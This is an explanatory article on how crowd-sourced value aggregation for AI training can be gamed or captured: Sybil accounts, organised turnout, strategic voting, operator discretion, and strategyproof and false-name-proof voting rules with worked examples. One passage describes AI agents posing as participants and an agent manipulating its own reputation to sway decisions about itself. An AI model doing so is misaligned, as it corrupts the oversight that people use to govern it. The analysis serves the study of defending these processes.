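# Capture and gaming of crowd-sourced value aggregation for AI training

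## How do crowd judgments about values become a training target for AI?

Crowd-sourced value aggregation methods collect many people's judgments about what matters and combine them into one result that can guide an AI model's behaviour. A language model first learns to predict text from a large body of writing. Its developer then trains it further, in a stage called post-training, to answer usefully, decline some requests and handle disputed subjects consistently. Someone has to decide what a good answer is when a user asks for advice about an abortion or a disobedient child. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, observed that this decision falls to fine-tuning teams at large companies, and that the companies are uneasy about making it. Value aggregation would give the public a share in the decision.

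Anyone with a stake in the result has a reason to game the process. An organised group can send its members to vote. One person can run Sybil accounts, which are several accounts presented as different people. A participant can vote strategically, reporting a judgment they do not hold to get an outcome they prefer. A group has captured the process if it gains lasting control that the rules' designers did not intend.

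The process has four steps. First, a company or research group recruits people, either by opening a website to anyone or by hiring a panel. It then collects their judgments, which may be rankings of answers, votes on short statements or interviews. Next, an algorithm combines the judgments into an alignment target, the data object that the model is meant to fit. Finally, the developer trains the model until its outputs score well against the target. Klingefjord and colleagues count three stages: eliciting values, reconciling them, and training. Recruitment deserves its own step in an analysis of gaming because the rules for who can join largely determine how hard it is to add fake participants.

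Aggregation also makes manipulation hard to trace. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) points out that when people disagree, fitting one score to all of them settles the conflict in favour of some and obscures how it was settled.

### Four routes to a target

The most common route runs through pairwise preferences. An annotator reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. A reward model, which is a second model trained on these choices, learns to give every answer a numerical score *r*. In the usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a randomly drawn annotator prefers answer *y* to answer *z* depends only on the gap between their scores:

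P(*y* preferred to *z*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(z)))

If three in four annotators prefer *y* to *z*, the fitted gap between their reward scores is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1. The developer then trains the language model towards high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting far from its starting behaviour. At the theoretical optimum, training multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(βr) and rescales, where r is the answer's score and β sets how strongly training favours high scores. The odds of *y* against *z* triple when β is 1 and rise 27-fold when β is 3. Halpern and colleagues warn that training can amplify seemingly minor errors in the reward model in this way.

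A constitution is a written statement of principles for an AI model's behaviour. A language model uses the developer's chosen text to generate comparisons, and the final model trains on them, so a few pages can replace many human labels. The public can supply the text. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) came from about 1,000 Americans who voted on candidate rules, or added their own, on Polis, an open-source platform for online deliberation.

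A moral graph starts with interviews, in which a chatbot questions each participant and condenses the answers into values cards, each a short written description of one value. Participants then judge which of two values is wiser in a given context, and each judgment adds to an arrow between the two cards. PageRank, an algorithm that scores a node by the scores of the nodes that point to it, then ranks the cards. Klingefjord and colleagues tried the process with 500 Americans on three deliberately divisive prompts. They built the graph but left training a model on it to future work.

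A developer can also use ratings from an existing crowd system. On Community Notes, a feature of the social network X, volunteers write notes that add context to posts and rate one another's notes. A proposal called reinforcement learning from community feedback would use those ratings as the reward in training. This saves the developer the cost of recruiting participants, but the ratings come from the platform's existing accounts, including any fake ones.

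### Counting, ranking a graph and bridging

The same crowd can produce different winners under different aggregation rules. In an invented case, 100 parents advise a chatbot on what to tell someone whose child will not obey. Seventy belong to a stricter group and thirty to a more lenient one, and they consider three values.

| Value | Strict parents who agree (of 70) | Lenient parents who agree (of 30) | Total votes | Agreement rates multiplied | PageRank score |
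|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep to clear rules | 63 (90%) | 3 (10%) | 66 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Stay calm and listen | 42 (60%) | 18 (60%) | 60 | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| Find the need behind the behaviour | 21 (30%) | 18 (60%) | 39 | 0.18 | 0.47 |

Counting votes gives the victory to clear rules, which has 66 supporters.

Bridging ranks items by support from people who usually disagree. Polis's bridging score, called group-informed consensus, multiplies the estimated agreement rates of the opinion groups. Community Notes also uses bridging, but with a different formula. Because Polis multiplies the rates, a value that one group rejects gets a low score, while calm listening ranks first because six in ten people in each group accept it.

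Ranking values with a graph instead requires asking parents which of two values is wiser. Suppose most parents who compare clear rules with calm listening choose calm listening, and most who compare calm listening with finding the need choose finding the need. The graph then has one arrow from clear rules to calm listening and another from calm listening to finding the need. Calm listening and finding the need each have one incoming arrow, but the arrow into finding the need comes from a value that has already gained score from another. PageRank in its usual setting, where a node passes on 85% of its score, therefore ranks finding the need first, although only 39 parents endorsed it in the vote.

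An attacker would need a different approach in each case. Seven extra votes for calm listening would overturn the result of the count. To make clear rules win under bridging, the attacker could add accounts that support clear rules and reject the other two values. This would take 190 accounts if the algorithm places them in the strict group, but only ten if it places them in the lenient group, where they raise the low agreement rate. Both figures assume that the groups otherwise stay the same. On the graph, the attacker needs to reverse only one comparison. Calm listening would win if most of the people who compared it with finding the need had chosen it, and those people may be few.

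Pairwise reward learning aggregates judgments by counting comparisons between answers. Halpern and colleagues show that in an idealised setting, where the true preference rates are known and each answer's score can be set independently, the reward model ranks answers by their Borda score. An answer's Borda score is the chance that a randomly drawn annotator prefers it to a randomly drawn rival. This ranking tends to favour broadly acceptable answers over divisive ones. It also depends on the pool of rivals, so adding near-copies of an existing answer can change the scores of the others. Someone who controls which answers annotators compare can therefore change the result without changing any annotator's opinion.

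Which rule is right depends partly on what one wants from a crowd. Klingefjord and colleagues object to both counting and bridging, arguing that values differ by context and that people improve their values as they learn. They write that averaging or looking for common ground would choose "the fat middle of wisdom, rather than the forward edge". A graph can rank a value highly even if few people hold it at the outset, provided many recognise it as an improvement once they see it. But the algorithm uses only the arrows in the graph. Without outside information, it cannot distinguish arrows that record moral learning from arrows drawn by a coordinated group.

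### What developers use now

Few deployed models, if any, get their values from open public voting. The evidence comes from two large developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, and others may work differently. Developers do train deployed models on human preference data, but Klingefjord and colleagues note that the comparisons usually come from paid labelers, whom the developer selects.

OpenAI describes how it intends its models to behave in its Model Spec, which *Our approach to the Model Spec* presents as a shared framework for training, evaluation and governance. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries. For each of 5 to 20 prompts on contested topics, participants ranked four candidate answers and explained their choices. A reasoning model ranked the same answers according to the existing Spec, and participants agreed with its ranking about 80% of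 the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

A researcher and, separately, an automated system then turned the disagreements into proposed changes to the Spec. Internal reviewers at OpenAI adopted some proposals, deferred others and set others aside for reasons of principle or feasibility. They also considered risks that could not be seen in the rankings, such as the risk that a more permissive rule would enable mass manipulation. Participants had no vote on the final wording.

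This leaves an outside group with little to capture. It would have to get many of its members onto a recruited panel and then get its proposals past the company's reviewers. Part of that protection could weaken as the number of participants grows. The researcher caught things that the automated system missed, such as the crowd's concern for indirect signs of suicidal intent, but OpenAI expects the researcher-led method to work poorly with more participants.

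A follow-up, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, January 2026), is a research dataset, not a rule for a deployed model. It contains about 15,000 criteria for judging answers across 986 prompts, all written or rated by participants in the same study. The researchers recommend using the criteria to diagnose models and study disagreement. In a check with 982 raters, raters preferred the answer that scored higher on these criteria a little over 60% of the time.

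The scoring rule for the full dataset is a technical choice that affects how much influence each participant has. Each criterion counts by its average rating, on a scale from −10 to 10, multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. When a participant wrote in a criterion, only that participant rated it. One person's criterion with a rating of 10 therefore counts as much as a criterion that sixteen people rated at 5 on average. This probably matters little in a panel of recruited strangers, but on an open website the rule would reward whoever submitted the most criteria and gave them the strongest possible ratings.

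Anthropic trains its Claude models on a constitution, which *Claude's new constitution* (Anthropic, 2026) describes as a crucial part of the training process. The public did not vote on it. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists five people, several Claude models and "many other contributors" as its authors, and acknowledges external reviewers. Anthropic has also sought advice by invitation. In The Indian Express's *Why Anthropic is turning to religion to shape Claude's values*, a rabbi and ethics professor who attended a meeting in April says the company wanted feedback on the constitution from different wisdom traditions. This kind of consultation has no vote that fake accounts could skew, so influence over it depends on who is invited and on the authors' judgment.

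Anthropic's larger studies of public opinion have a different purpose, which the company describes as research into public hopes and fears. Anthropic (2026) surveyed 51,993 Americans through the polling firm YouGov, and Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports on interviews with Claude users in 159 countries. The YouGov survey helps explain why public input is appealing, since only 15% of respondents trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used.

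Collective Constitutional AI, a research trial, reached the training step in 2023. Anthropic thought it might be one of the first cases in which members of the public had collectively directed a language model's behaviour through online deliberation. The moral graph is at an earlier stage, since it has been tested as a way to elicit values but no model has been trained on it.

*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) suggests that a council of 100 randomly selected citizens should choose three model constitutions, and that a developer should have to adopt one of them to win federal contracts. Random selection would keep organised volunteers from filling the council. But members of the public could nominate a constitution by gathering 100,000 electronic signatures, so a campaign with enough money or enough false identities could put its own text before the council.

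### Robustness among the criteria for a target

Developers say that they want to widen participation. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* states an intention to consider "much more broad public input" in future versions. The stakes of manipulation would rise with every step in that direction, and Klingefjord and colleagues make resistance to it one of six criteria that an alignment target should meet:

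- Fine-grained: the target gives specific guidance for specific situations, where a vague principle would leave the model to guess.
- Generalizable: its values carry over to situations that nobody has described in advance.
- Scalable: the values become wiser, and cover more contexts, as more people take part.
- Robust: a resourceful third party finds the target hard to influence.
- Legitimate: the people whom the model affects recognise and endorse the values in it.
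- Auditable: people can explore how the target came about and see which values bore on a particular output.

They find ordinary preference training weak by this standard, because a third party could bribe the labelers or, less directly, change the political climate in which they judge. Auditability supports robustness because investigators can check a visible trail from participant to target. Scalability can work against robustness, because when a process improves with every new participant, the people running it have a reason to make joining easy, which is also what an operator of Sybil accounts needs.

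Klingefjord and colleagues offer evidence for only part of their own definition of robustness. Their experiment examines persuasion, factions and ideological slogans among well-meaning participants, such as people who repeat a phrase about an issue they have not thought through. They leave hacking and sophisticated bad actors to later work, and say that malicious ideological actors will require other measures.

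## Who could skew the result, and when is organised participation capture?

Five kinds of actor could skew a crowd-sourced alignment target: organised groups of real people, a single actor with many accounts, individuals who vote strategically, AI agents posing as participants, and the operators who run the process. Any of them may want to promote a value or suppress a rival one. Some may want to discredit the process so that the developer abandons it. The aim matters for defence because exposing fake accounts defeats an actor who wants to promote a value but may help one who wants the public to distrust the result.

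An organised group controls how many of its members take part and, to some degree, what they say. It normally wants to promote a value its members hold or suppress one they object to. Its size limits its influence, since each member brings one genuine account.

An actor with Sybil accounts has no such limit and can pursue any of these aims. The tactic is old enough to appear in Shakespeare, where Cassius forges letters from several citizens to convince Brutus that the public is behind him, as The Regulatory Review's *Improving the Management of Public Comments in a Digital Age* (2021) recalls. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, took public comments on repealing net neutrality, the rules that barred internet providers from slowing or blocking websites. New York's attorney general later found that 18 million of the 22 million comments were fake,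 according to Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021). A broadband industry group spent $4.2 million, or about 50 cents per comment, to generate more than 8.5 million of them, according to The Republic's *NY AG*. A college student apparently submitted another 7.7 million, according to The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality*.

A strategic voter controls only their own vote. A parent who wants clear rules to win might reject calm listening, even though they approve of it, because it is the main rival. One such vote rarely changes the result, but an organised group can ask all its members to do the same.

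AI agents let an operator of fake accounts produce more submissions and vary them more. Schneier on Security (2021) observed that investigators caught the FCC scheme because it was relatively crude, and warned that AI could produce genuine-seeming comments at scale. An agent could also affect decisions about itself. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a mathematical model of how people might govern deployed AI agents, allows for an agent that manipulates its own reputation. The model bases decisions on the breadth of support multiplied by its strength, so faking broad support directly affects the outcome. The paper leaves robustness to such manipulation as an open problem.

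Operators can skew the result because they control recruitment, the questions and the algorithm. An operator who did so would usually want to promote or suppress particular values while keeping the process credible, since a public mandate would help hide the manipulation. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) warns that a dominant actor could use alignment methods to make a model withhold historical facts or political opinions, or give slanted answers.

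### Standing, measurement and aggregation

Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, classifies these interventions by what they change. He defines manipulation as any action that alters society's aggregate values so that the resulting choice suits the actor better. This definition covers both genocide and ethics teaching, so an action can be manipulation without being wrong.

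An actor can skew the result by changing standing (who counts), measurement (how each person's values are measured) or aggregation (how those values are combined). Baum divides each into design (the rules built into the system) and implementation (what happens when the system is in use). The political examples below are his.

| What changes | Stage | Political example | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
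| Standing | Design | Give standing only to allies | A developer recruits its panel only from customers who like its current policies |
| Standing | Implementation | Kill rivals | One actor registers thousands of AI agents as participants |
| Measurement | Design | Ask loaded questions | A developer words a chatbot's interview questions to steer people towards one value |
| Measurement | Implementation | Forcibly assimilate rivals | A recommender system hides some ideas from people for months before they answer |
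| Aggregation | Design | Gerrymander | A developer divides participants into groups so that its preferred value has support in each |
| Aggregation | Implementation | None | None |

The recommender example draws on *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), which argues that as AI systems become the main filter on which ideas reach people, even a modest bias could compound over months or years and change what people want. A consultation with honest participants and fair rules would then accurately record values that someone else had already shifted.

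Baum leaves the last row empty because he counts any change to how values are combined as a change of design, even one made while the system is running, such as a hacker altering the vote tabulation. This works when the combining rule gives each person a fixed weight, but it works less well for Polis, where the algorithm uses participants' votes to sort them into opinion groups. In the earlier example of the 100 parents, an attacker needed far fewer accounts in the smaller, lenient group. Real people could exploit the same difference by voting on other statements so that the algorithm moves them into the smaller group. Baum could file this under measurement, since they misreport their views, but the gain comes from the weight that the algorithm then gives them. The empty row therefore doesn't reliably show where a bridging system is safe.

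### When a congregation turns out

Suppose a developer opens a website to the 10,000 adults of a town and asks how a chatbot should advise someone who is considering an abortion. A church asks its 1,000 members to take part, and 600 do, all answering sincerely. Of the other 9,000 adults, 450 take part. Church members are 10% of the town's adults but 57% of the participants. The same could happen if a union or a fan community organised its members.

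On one view, this is ordinary democratic mobilisation, since everyone could take part and nobody lied. Organisations have long brought people into politics who would not have come alone, and a rule against organised participants would penalise people for associating. Baum lists encouraging people to participate among the arguably more ethical ways of affecting standing. High turnout may also show that church members care more about the question, and he considers it ethically defensible to give more weight to strongly held values.

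US administrative practice offers some support for distinguishing organised participation from capture. *Managing Mass, Computer-Generated, and Falsely Attributed Comments* (2021), a recommendation by the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal advisory body, treats organised mass comments differently from computer-generated comments and those submitted in another person's name. It says that only the latter two may mislead an agency, and that widespread participation, including through mass comments, is not in itself a problem. It suggests that organisers submit one comment with many signatures.

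But the recommendation does not address how much the number of comments should count. Randolph May, a senior fellow of the body, added a statement that he shared a colleague's concern that the public mistakes the comment process for a plebiscite. An agency can treat 600 identical letters as one argument and answer it once, but a value aggregation algorithm has to count the 600 participants somehow. The distinction that helps the agency therefore does not settle the church's case.

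The opposing view is that the church has captured the result, because the chatbot will advise all 10,000 adults and the result mostly reflects who was organised. Training on pooled preferences reproduces unequal turnout in the model. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, show that under certain assumptions such a model has the same average effect on people's welfare as one that answers each question by picking a labeler at random and following that person's choice. One of these assumptions is that the model receives the same mix of questions in use as in training. If every participant in the town supplied equally many labels on each question, the chatbot would in effect follow a church member 57% of the time.

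*Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) distinguishes instrumental reasons for democratic alignment, which rest on better consequences, from non-instrumental ones. The town's result is open to objections of both kinds. The instrumental objection is that the result is a poor guide to what would serve residents. The non-instrumental objection is that the absent residents deserved an equal say, even if the result suits them. A statistical correction might answer the first objection, but answering the second requires giving those residents a real opportunity to take part.

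### Four tests

Honesty, one person one voice, disclosure and representativeness could each help to separate campaigning from capture.

Under a test of honesty, participants must believe what they submit. The church passes, but the broadband campaign fails because, according to Law & Crime's *The FCC Received 22 Million Comments*, its comments used real people's names and personal information without their knowledge or consent. Honesty is hard to judge from text, however. Six hundred members who paste the same sentence may all believe it. Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Full-Stack Alignment* that a slogan such as "Family Values" may signal loyalty to a group or abbreviate a considered position.

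The rule of one person, one voice is easier to apply where an operator can check identities. It still allows a church to organise its members to take part, but it rules out one student submitting 7.7 million comments.

A disclosure test requires organisers to say who they are and what they are asking people to do. The church passes if its appeal is public, whereas the attorney general's office called the broadband effort a secret campaign. In *Millions of fake commenters asked the FCC to end net neutrality*, the sociologist Edward Walker mentions a long-standing proposal to make companies and interest groups disclose what they spend on grassroots lobbying. Disclosure would help readers judge a result but would not change the count.

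The only objection to the church's majority is that it is unrepresentative. The developer could correct this by weighting each church participant as 1.67 people and each other participant as 20, which would restore the two groups' true shares of 10% and 90%. But a sincere church member would then have one twelfth of the influence of a neighbour outside the church, which conflicts with the principle of one person, one voice. The weighting would also reward members for pretending to be non-members, since doing so would give them twelve times as much influence. Even then, the 450 participants from outside the church chose to take part, so they may not resemble the 8,550 non-members who stayed away.

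The church can make sure its members are honest, vote once and disclose the campaign, but it cannot control whether other residents turn up. It seems fairer to call its drive campaigning than capture, and to fault the developer if the developer presents the result as the town's values. The drive would become capture if the church used its majority to gain lasting control that the rules were not meant to allow, for example by choosing moderators who then rejected other residents' statements.

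### Can the crowd judge its own manipulation?

The developer could not settle the matter by asking the participants whether turnout drives are acceptable. The 600 church members are the majority, and they would probably say yes. *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2020) argues that society has no single aggregate ethical view, because different decisions about standing, measurement and aggregation produce different ones. A standard for good and bad manipulation affects who counts and how, so it helps determine the aggregate, and deriving the standard from the aggregate would be circular.

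He offers three possible grounds for calling a manipulation bad:

- An existing social choice process, such as a country's laws, opposes it.
- It worsens the rules on standing, measurement or aggregation.
- It is wrong under an ethical theory that does not depend on collective choice.

Baum's test case is an actor who kills everyone with opposing values before an AI system measures the values of the people still alive. If all living adults have standing, the killings break no rule about standing, because the dead have none. The law is grounds for condemning the killings if a social choice process produced it. In an authoritarian state, the only grounds would be an independent ethical theory. Baum concludes that AI ethics should not rely exclusively on social choice.

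The best reply is that one collective procedure can set the standard for another. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) propose that questions such as how much weight each group should have "should themselves be answered democratically", for instance by a deliberative council with expert advisers. In the town, a council of 100 randomly chosen adults could set the rules on turnout drives and weights before the website opened. About ten would belong to the church, so the church would have a negligible chance of a majority. Later participants could not change the standard by turning up in large numbers. Baum's own appeal to existing law works the same way, because an earlier collective process made the law.

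This answers the charge that the website is circular, but it doesn't explain where the first procedure gets its authority. Someone must decide that the council represents the town's adults and not, say, all the chatbot's users, and must choose what to ask it. The mathematical work of Wojtowicz and colleagues has the same limit. One of their rules gives participants no reason to misreport as long as the designer sets each person's weight independently of the reports, but such choices "concentrate power in whoever sets them", and the paper leaves open who that should be. Baum's argument therefore rules out a process that certifies itself but not democratic standards, though at some point these depend on a judgment that was not made by vote.

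His own alternative is a hybrid in which an AI system mainly maximises total wellbeing and follows the public's values where doing so sacrifices little wellbeing. This faces a similar difficulty, because someone would still have to choose and define that goal. He accepts that designers can manipulate any ethical framework.

### Operator discretion

A council could set the main rules, but the people running the process would still make many smaller decisions. Baum describes how designers could abuse this discretion without obviously breaking the rules. They could deliberately choose whichever ethically defensible option is most likely to give the outcome they want. He compares such a biased process to the sham elections that authoritarian governments use to appear legitimate. Outsiders can exploit the same discretion by deceiving or pressuring the staff.

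The operator's influence begins with choosing the questions. Edelman and colleagues note that there are infinitely many possible comparisons between options, so anyone who wants to learn people's values needs some theory of value to pick a tiny subset. The seed statements an operator writes to start a discussion similarly affect what the votes can show. If every seed statement about abortion concerns the law, the votes will show how people divide over the law but little about how they would comfort a frightened user.

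Moderation determines which answers count as values. Edelman and colleagues group "follow Biblical teachings" with "pro-life" and "pro-choice" as ideological blanket statements. They favour the moral graph's interviews, which are designed to get past such statements to what a person attends to when choosing, such as whether a reply is kind or supportive. They say that this restricts the form of a value but not its content. This restriction would probably weaken a campaign built on a slogan. But some of the 600 church members may hold the authority of scripture itself as their value, and the format excludes the answer they meant to give.

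Merging similar answers can change the winner. Suppose 40 people choose clear rules, 35 choose calm listening and 25 choose finding the need behind the behaviour. Clear rules wins, but if the operator merges the other two into "understand the child", the merged value wins with 60. Using language models to merge answers could make these decisions less predictable. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) cites experiments by Zhu and colleagues in which model-written summaries systematically under-represented minority views and varied with the order of the inputs.

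A cut-off then determines how much of the ranking reaches the model. For the Collective Constitutional AI trial, the researchers reduced the public's suggestions to 75 principles, according to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026). In the example of the 100 parents, a cut-off of 0.3 on the bridging scores admits only calm listening, while one of 0.05 admits all three values, including clear rules, which only one in ten lenient parents accepted.

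Discretion also protects the process, since a moderator can remove spam and a reviewer can catch a dangerous proposal. Outsiders can check some uses of discretion if the operator publishes the raw votes and original statements, because they can then recompute the ranking after merging statements differently or changing the cut-offs. But they can't tell how people would have voted on questions the operator never asked, or on statements a moderator removed before anyone saw them.

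## Can a voting rule remove the reason to misreport?

A voting rule might give participants no reason to answer questions falsely, though it cannot repair a badly chosen set of questions. A rule is strategyproof if no single participant can gain by misreporting, whatever everyone else reports. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved separately in the 1970s, shows that few rules meet this standard.

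The theorem covers rules that pick one winner from people's rankings of the options. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) states it for rules that meet three conditions: the rule is deterministic, so the same ballots always give the same winner; at least three options can each win on some set of ballots; and there is no dictator, a voter whose first choice always wins. If people may rank the options in any order, then under every such rule there is some set of ballots where one voter gains by lying about their ranking.

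Suppose five parents rank three values for a chatbot's advice on a disobedient child. Under the Borda rule, a value gets two points for each first place and one for each second place. The developer breaks ties in favour of clear rules, its current policy.

| Ballots (first, second, last) | Clear rules | Calm listening | Finding the need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two parents: rules, calm, need | 4 | 2 | 0 |
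| Third parent: calm, rules, need | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Fourth parent: calm, need, rules | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Fifth parent: need, rules, calm | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| **Total if all are honest** | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| **Total if the third parent reports calm, need, rules** | 5 | 6 | 4 |

If everyone votes honestly, "clear rules" wins on the tie-break. The third parent prefers "calm listening" and can make it win by ranking "clear rules" last instead of second.

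Reward learning has this weakness too, because in the idealised setting described earlier it ranks answers by their Borda scores. Halpern and colleagues add that many prominent deployments first replace the annotators' split on each pair of answers with the majority's choice. That produces the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many pairwise contests they win, and the theorem also applies to that rule.

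A lie can also backfire. If the other four parents had all put calm listening last and split evenly between the other two values, the third parent's false ballot would have turned a one-point win for clear rules into a one-point win for finding the need, this parent's last choice. *It's Not All Black and White* (2025) defines a weaker standard, which a rule meets if every lie that could help the voter could also hurt them. This might keep a lone participant honest when they know little about the other votes, but it offers less protection against an organiser who can predict those votes.

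### Ways around the theorem

With two options, majority voting is strategyproof, since a false vote can only help the option the voter likes less. With more options, a designer can look for questions on which people's preferences follow a pattern. Someone whose ideal strictness for a chatbot's advice is 7 out of 10 presumably prefers 6 to 5, and 5 to 4. If everyone has one ideal point on a single scale and likes results less the further they are from it in either direction, choosing the median report is strategyproof.

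Suppose five people report 4, 5, 5, 6 and 7. The mean is 5.4 and the median is 5. If the person whose ideal is 7 reports 10 instead, the mean rises to 6.0, which is closer to what they want, but the median stays at 5. Their report was already above the median, so a higher one doesn't change it, and a report below 5 couldn't bring the median closer to 7.

A rule can also remove the reason to lie by using chance. A random dictatorship draws one participant at random and follows that person's report. Nobody gains by lying, because a report matters only when it decides the outcome. Wojtowicz and colleagues also describe a less arbitrary rule, voting by issues, which takes a separate vote on each choice between two answers. It records only which answer a participant prefers, so nobody gains by exaggerating how much they care. The proof assumes that a person's total benefit from the model is the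 sum of the benefits on each question. They also show that any strategyproof method in their setting works as if it offered each participant a menu of possible model behaviours and chose that person's favourite. Lying can't enlarge the menu, because the other participants' reports determine it.

A designer could also use payments. Under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, each participant pays for the loss their report imposes on others, which makes honest reporting the best strategy. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) notes that the classical version requires participants to disclose their entire cost functions. Using the mechanism in a consultation about values would also tie influence to willingness to pay.

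None of these rules guarantees honest reports, because people may not realise that honesty is in their interest. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) cites laboratory experiments in which people sometimes misreported under strategyproof rules. A developer would have to explain the rule well enough for participants to trust it.

### One person, several ballots

Strategyproofness protects against false reports from a fixed set of voters, but not against added voters. Suppose the five people above are honest, but someone adds three fake accounts that each report 10. The reports are now 4, 5, 5, 6, 7, 10, 10 and 10, and the median, halfway between the two middle reports, rises from 5 to 6.5. (With an even number of reports, averaging the middle two also gives the people who made them a reason to exaggerate. A strictly strategyproof version would take the lower one, here 6.) With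 six fake accounts, the attacker has a majority and can set the median at 10.

A voting rule is false-name-proof if nobody can gain by voting under extra identities. *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation* (2025) reports that when people may hold any preferences, the only rules that meet a strong version of this standard are those that choose the same outcome however people vote.

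Restricting preferences helps only a little. Suppose a crowd is choosing which principles to include in a constitution, any combination is possible, and nobody's view of one principle depends on which others get in. The same paper cites a proof by Fioravanti and Massó that a rule which is both strategyproof and false-name-proof must then admit each principle either on a single vote or only by unanimous vote. Any threshold in between depends on the number of votes, which fake accounts can change. Among 1,000 participants, a single-vote rule would admit almost every principle, and a unanimity rule would admit almost none. A usable rule therefore needs something outside the ballots, such as identity checks, to limit the number of accounts.

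Coalitions of real people are easier to resist, at least when people vote on a single numerical scale. The median is then group-strategyproof, meaning that no group can misreport in a way that benefits all its members. To raise the median, someone whose ideal is at or below it has to report a number above it, and that person is worse off when the median rises. An organiser would have to compensate them, for instance with money.

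### Training on labels from strategic people

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) apply the median to preference training in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Their results are mathematical, and they do not test the method on a language model.

In their model, *k* labelers each compare *n* pairs of answers that someone else has selected. Every answer has known scores on *d* features, such as firmness and warmth. A labeler's true value for an answer is a weighted sum of these scores, and the labeler's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula. A strategic labeler answers as if they had different weights. Training is strategyproof if, for every labeler *i*, every set of labels from the others and every false set of weights,

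J_i(honest labels, others' labels) ≥ J_i(false labels, others' labels)

where J_i is the expected value of the final model to labeler *i*, judged by that labeler's true weights. If lying can gain a labeler at most ε, the method is ε-strategyproof. The definition covers people who answer consistently as if they had other weights. It does not cover those who flip particular labels after seeing what their honest answers would be.

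Existing methods give labelers a reason to misreport. In one example, the first labeler values only firmness and the second values only warmth. Answer A scores 1/2 on both, while answer B scores 3/4 on firmness and 0 on warmth. If both labelers are honest, a method that maximises total reported value chooses A, which totals 1, over B, which totals 3/4. If the first labeler pretends to dislike warmth as much as they like firmness, A's total falls to 1/2 and B wins. The lie raises that labeler's own value from 1/2 to 3/4. Kleine Buening and colleagues find the same weakness in a method that maximises the value to the worst-off labeler.

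One liar can do far more damage than the liar gains. As a numerical example of the construction in the proof, suppose ten labelers each give one feature a weight of 1, and an eleventh values only a second feature, with a weight of 1. Nobody may report a weight above 10. Answer A scores almost 1 on the first feature. Answer B scores only 0.01 on the second. B also scores very slightly more on a third feature, which nobody values, than A does on the first. The eleventh labeler falsely reports a weight of 10 for the third feature, and B narrowly wins. The true total value falls from about 10 to 0.01, and the liar receives all of the remaining 0.01.

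This is a worst case, and it depends on one person being able to claim a preference ten times as strong as anyone else's. The paper defines welfare as an average over labelers, but its proof gives the loss as a total. The proportion lost is the same either way.

Entirely removing the incentive to misreport can greatly reduce welfare. The paper proves that, in the worst case, a strategyproof training method with *k* labelers can achieve only 1/*k* of the best possible welfare, or 1% with 100 labelers. The proof treats the training method as a voting rule and applies the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, under which a strategyproof rule must either let one labeler dictate the outcome or choose between two fixed options. That labeler may want something that is worthless to everyone else, and the two fixed options may both be bad. Neither more data nor randomisation improves the bound.

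Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore settle for approximate strategyproofness. Their method, the pessimistic median, works as follows:

1. Estimate each labeler's weights separately from that labeler's own comparisons.
2. Draw a region around each estimate that probably contains the weights the labeler was using.
3. Take the median weight across labelers for each feature, and repeat this for every combination of weights that the regions allow.
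4. Score each possible model by the worst result that any of these medians gives it.
5. Choose the model with the best such score.

The median limits exaggeration, as it did on the strictness scale. If the algorithm knew the reported weights exactly, honesty would be every labeler's best strategy. It has to estimate them, and estimation errors can change a median in ways that make a lie pay. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gain from lying is at most a constant times

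κ_i × √((d + log(k/δ)) / n)

The factor κ_i is smaller when labeler *i*'s comparisons are informative about every model that training might produce. Four times as many comparisons would halve the bound if coverage stayed the same.

This guarantee depends on the strong assumption that training can adjust each feature independently. The example with answers A and B violates this assumption, since choosing more firmness means accepting less warmth. Real answers often involve such trade-offs.

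The method also sacrifices some quality. The paper bounds the shortfall from the best possible average welfare by the sum of two terms, where *k* is the number of labelers and *n* is the number of comparisons each one makes. The first term shrinks in proportion to 1/√*k*, and the second grows in proportion to *k*/√*n*. Leaving logarithms and coverage aside, doubling the number of labelers requires four times as many comparisons from each, or eight times as many in total, to keep the second term from growing. The method is therefore poorly suited to a consultation that recruits many people and asks each for a few judgments.

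The shrinking term seems to depend on an assumption the paper does not state. According to the proof, the median weight approaches the average weight as labelers join, but this fails when opinion is lopsided. Suppose 60% of labelers give a feature a weight of −0.1 and 40% give it +1. The average is +0.34 and the median is −0.1, however many people take part. The method would steer the model away from a feature that is valuable on average. A median stops exaggeration by ignoring how strongly people say they feel, so it also ignores real strength of feeling.

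### Learned rules and AI voters

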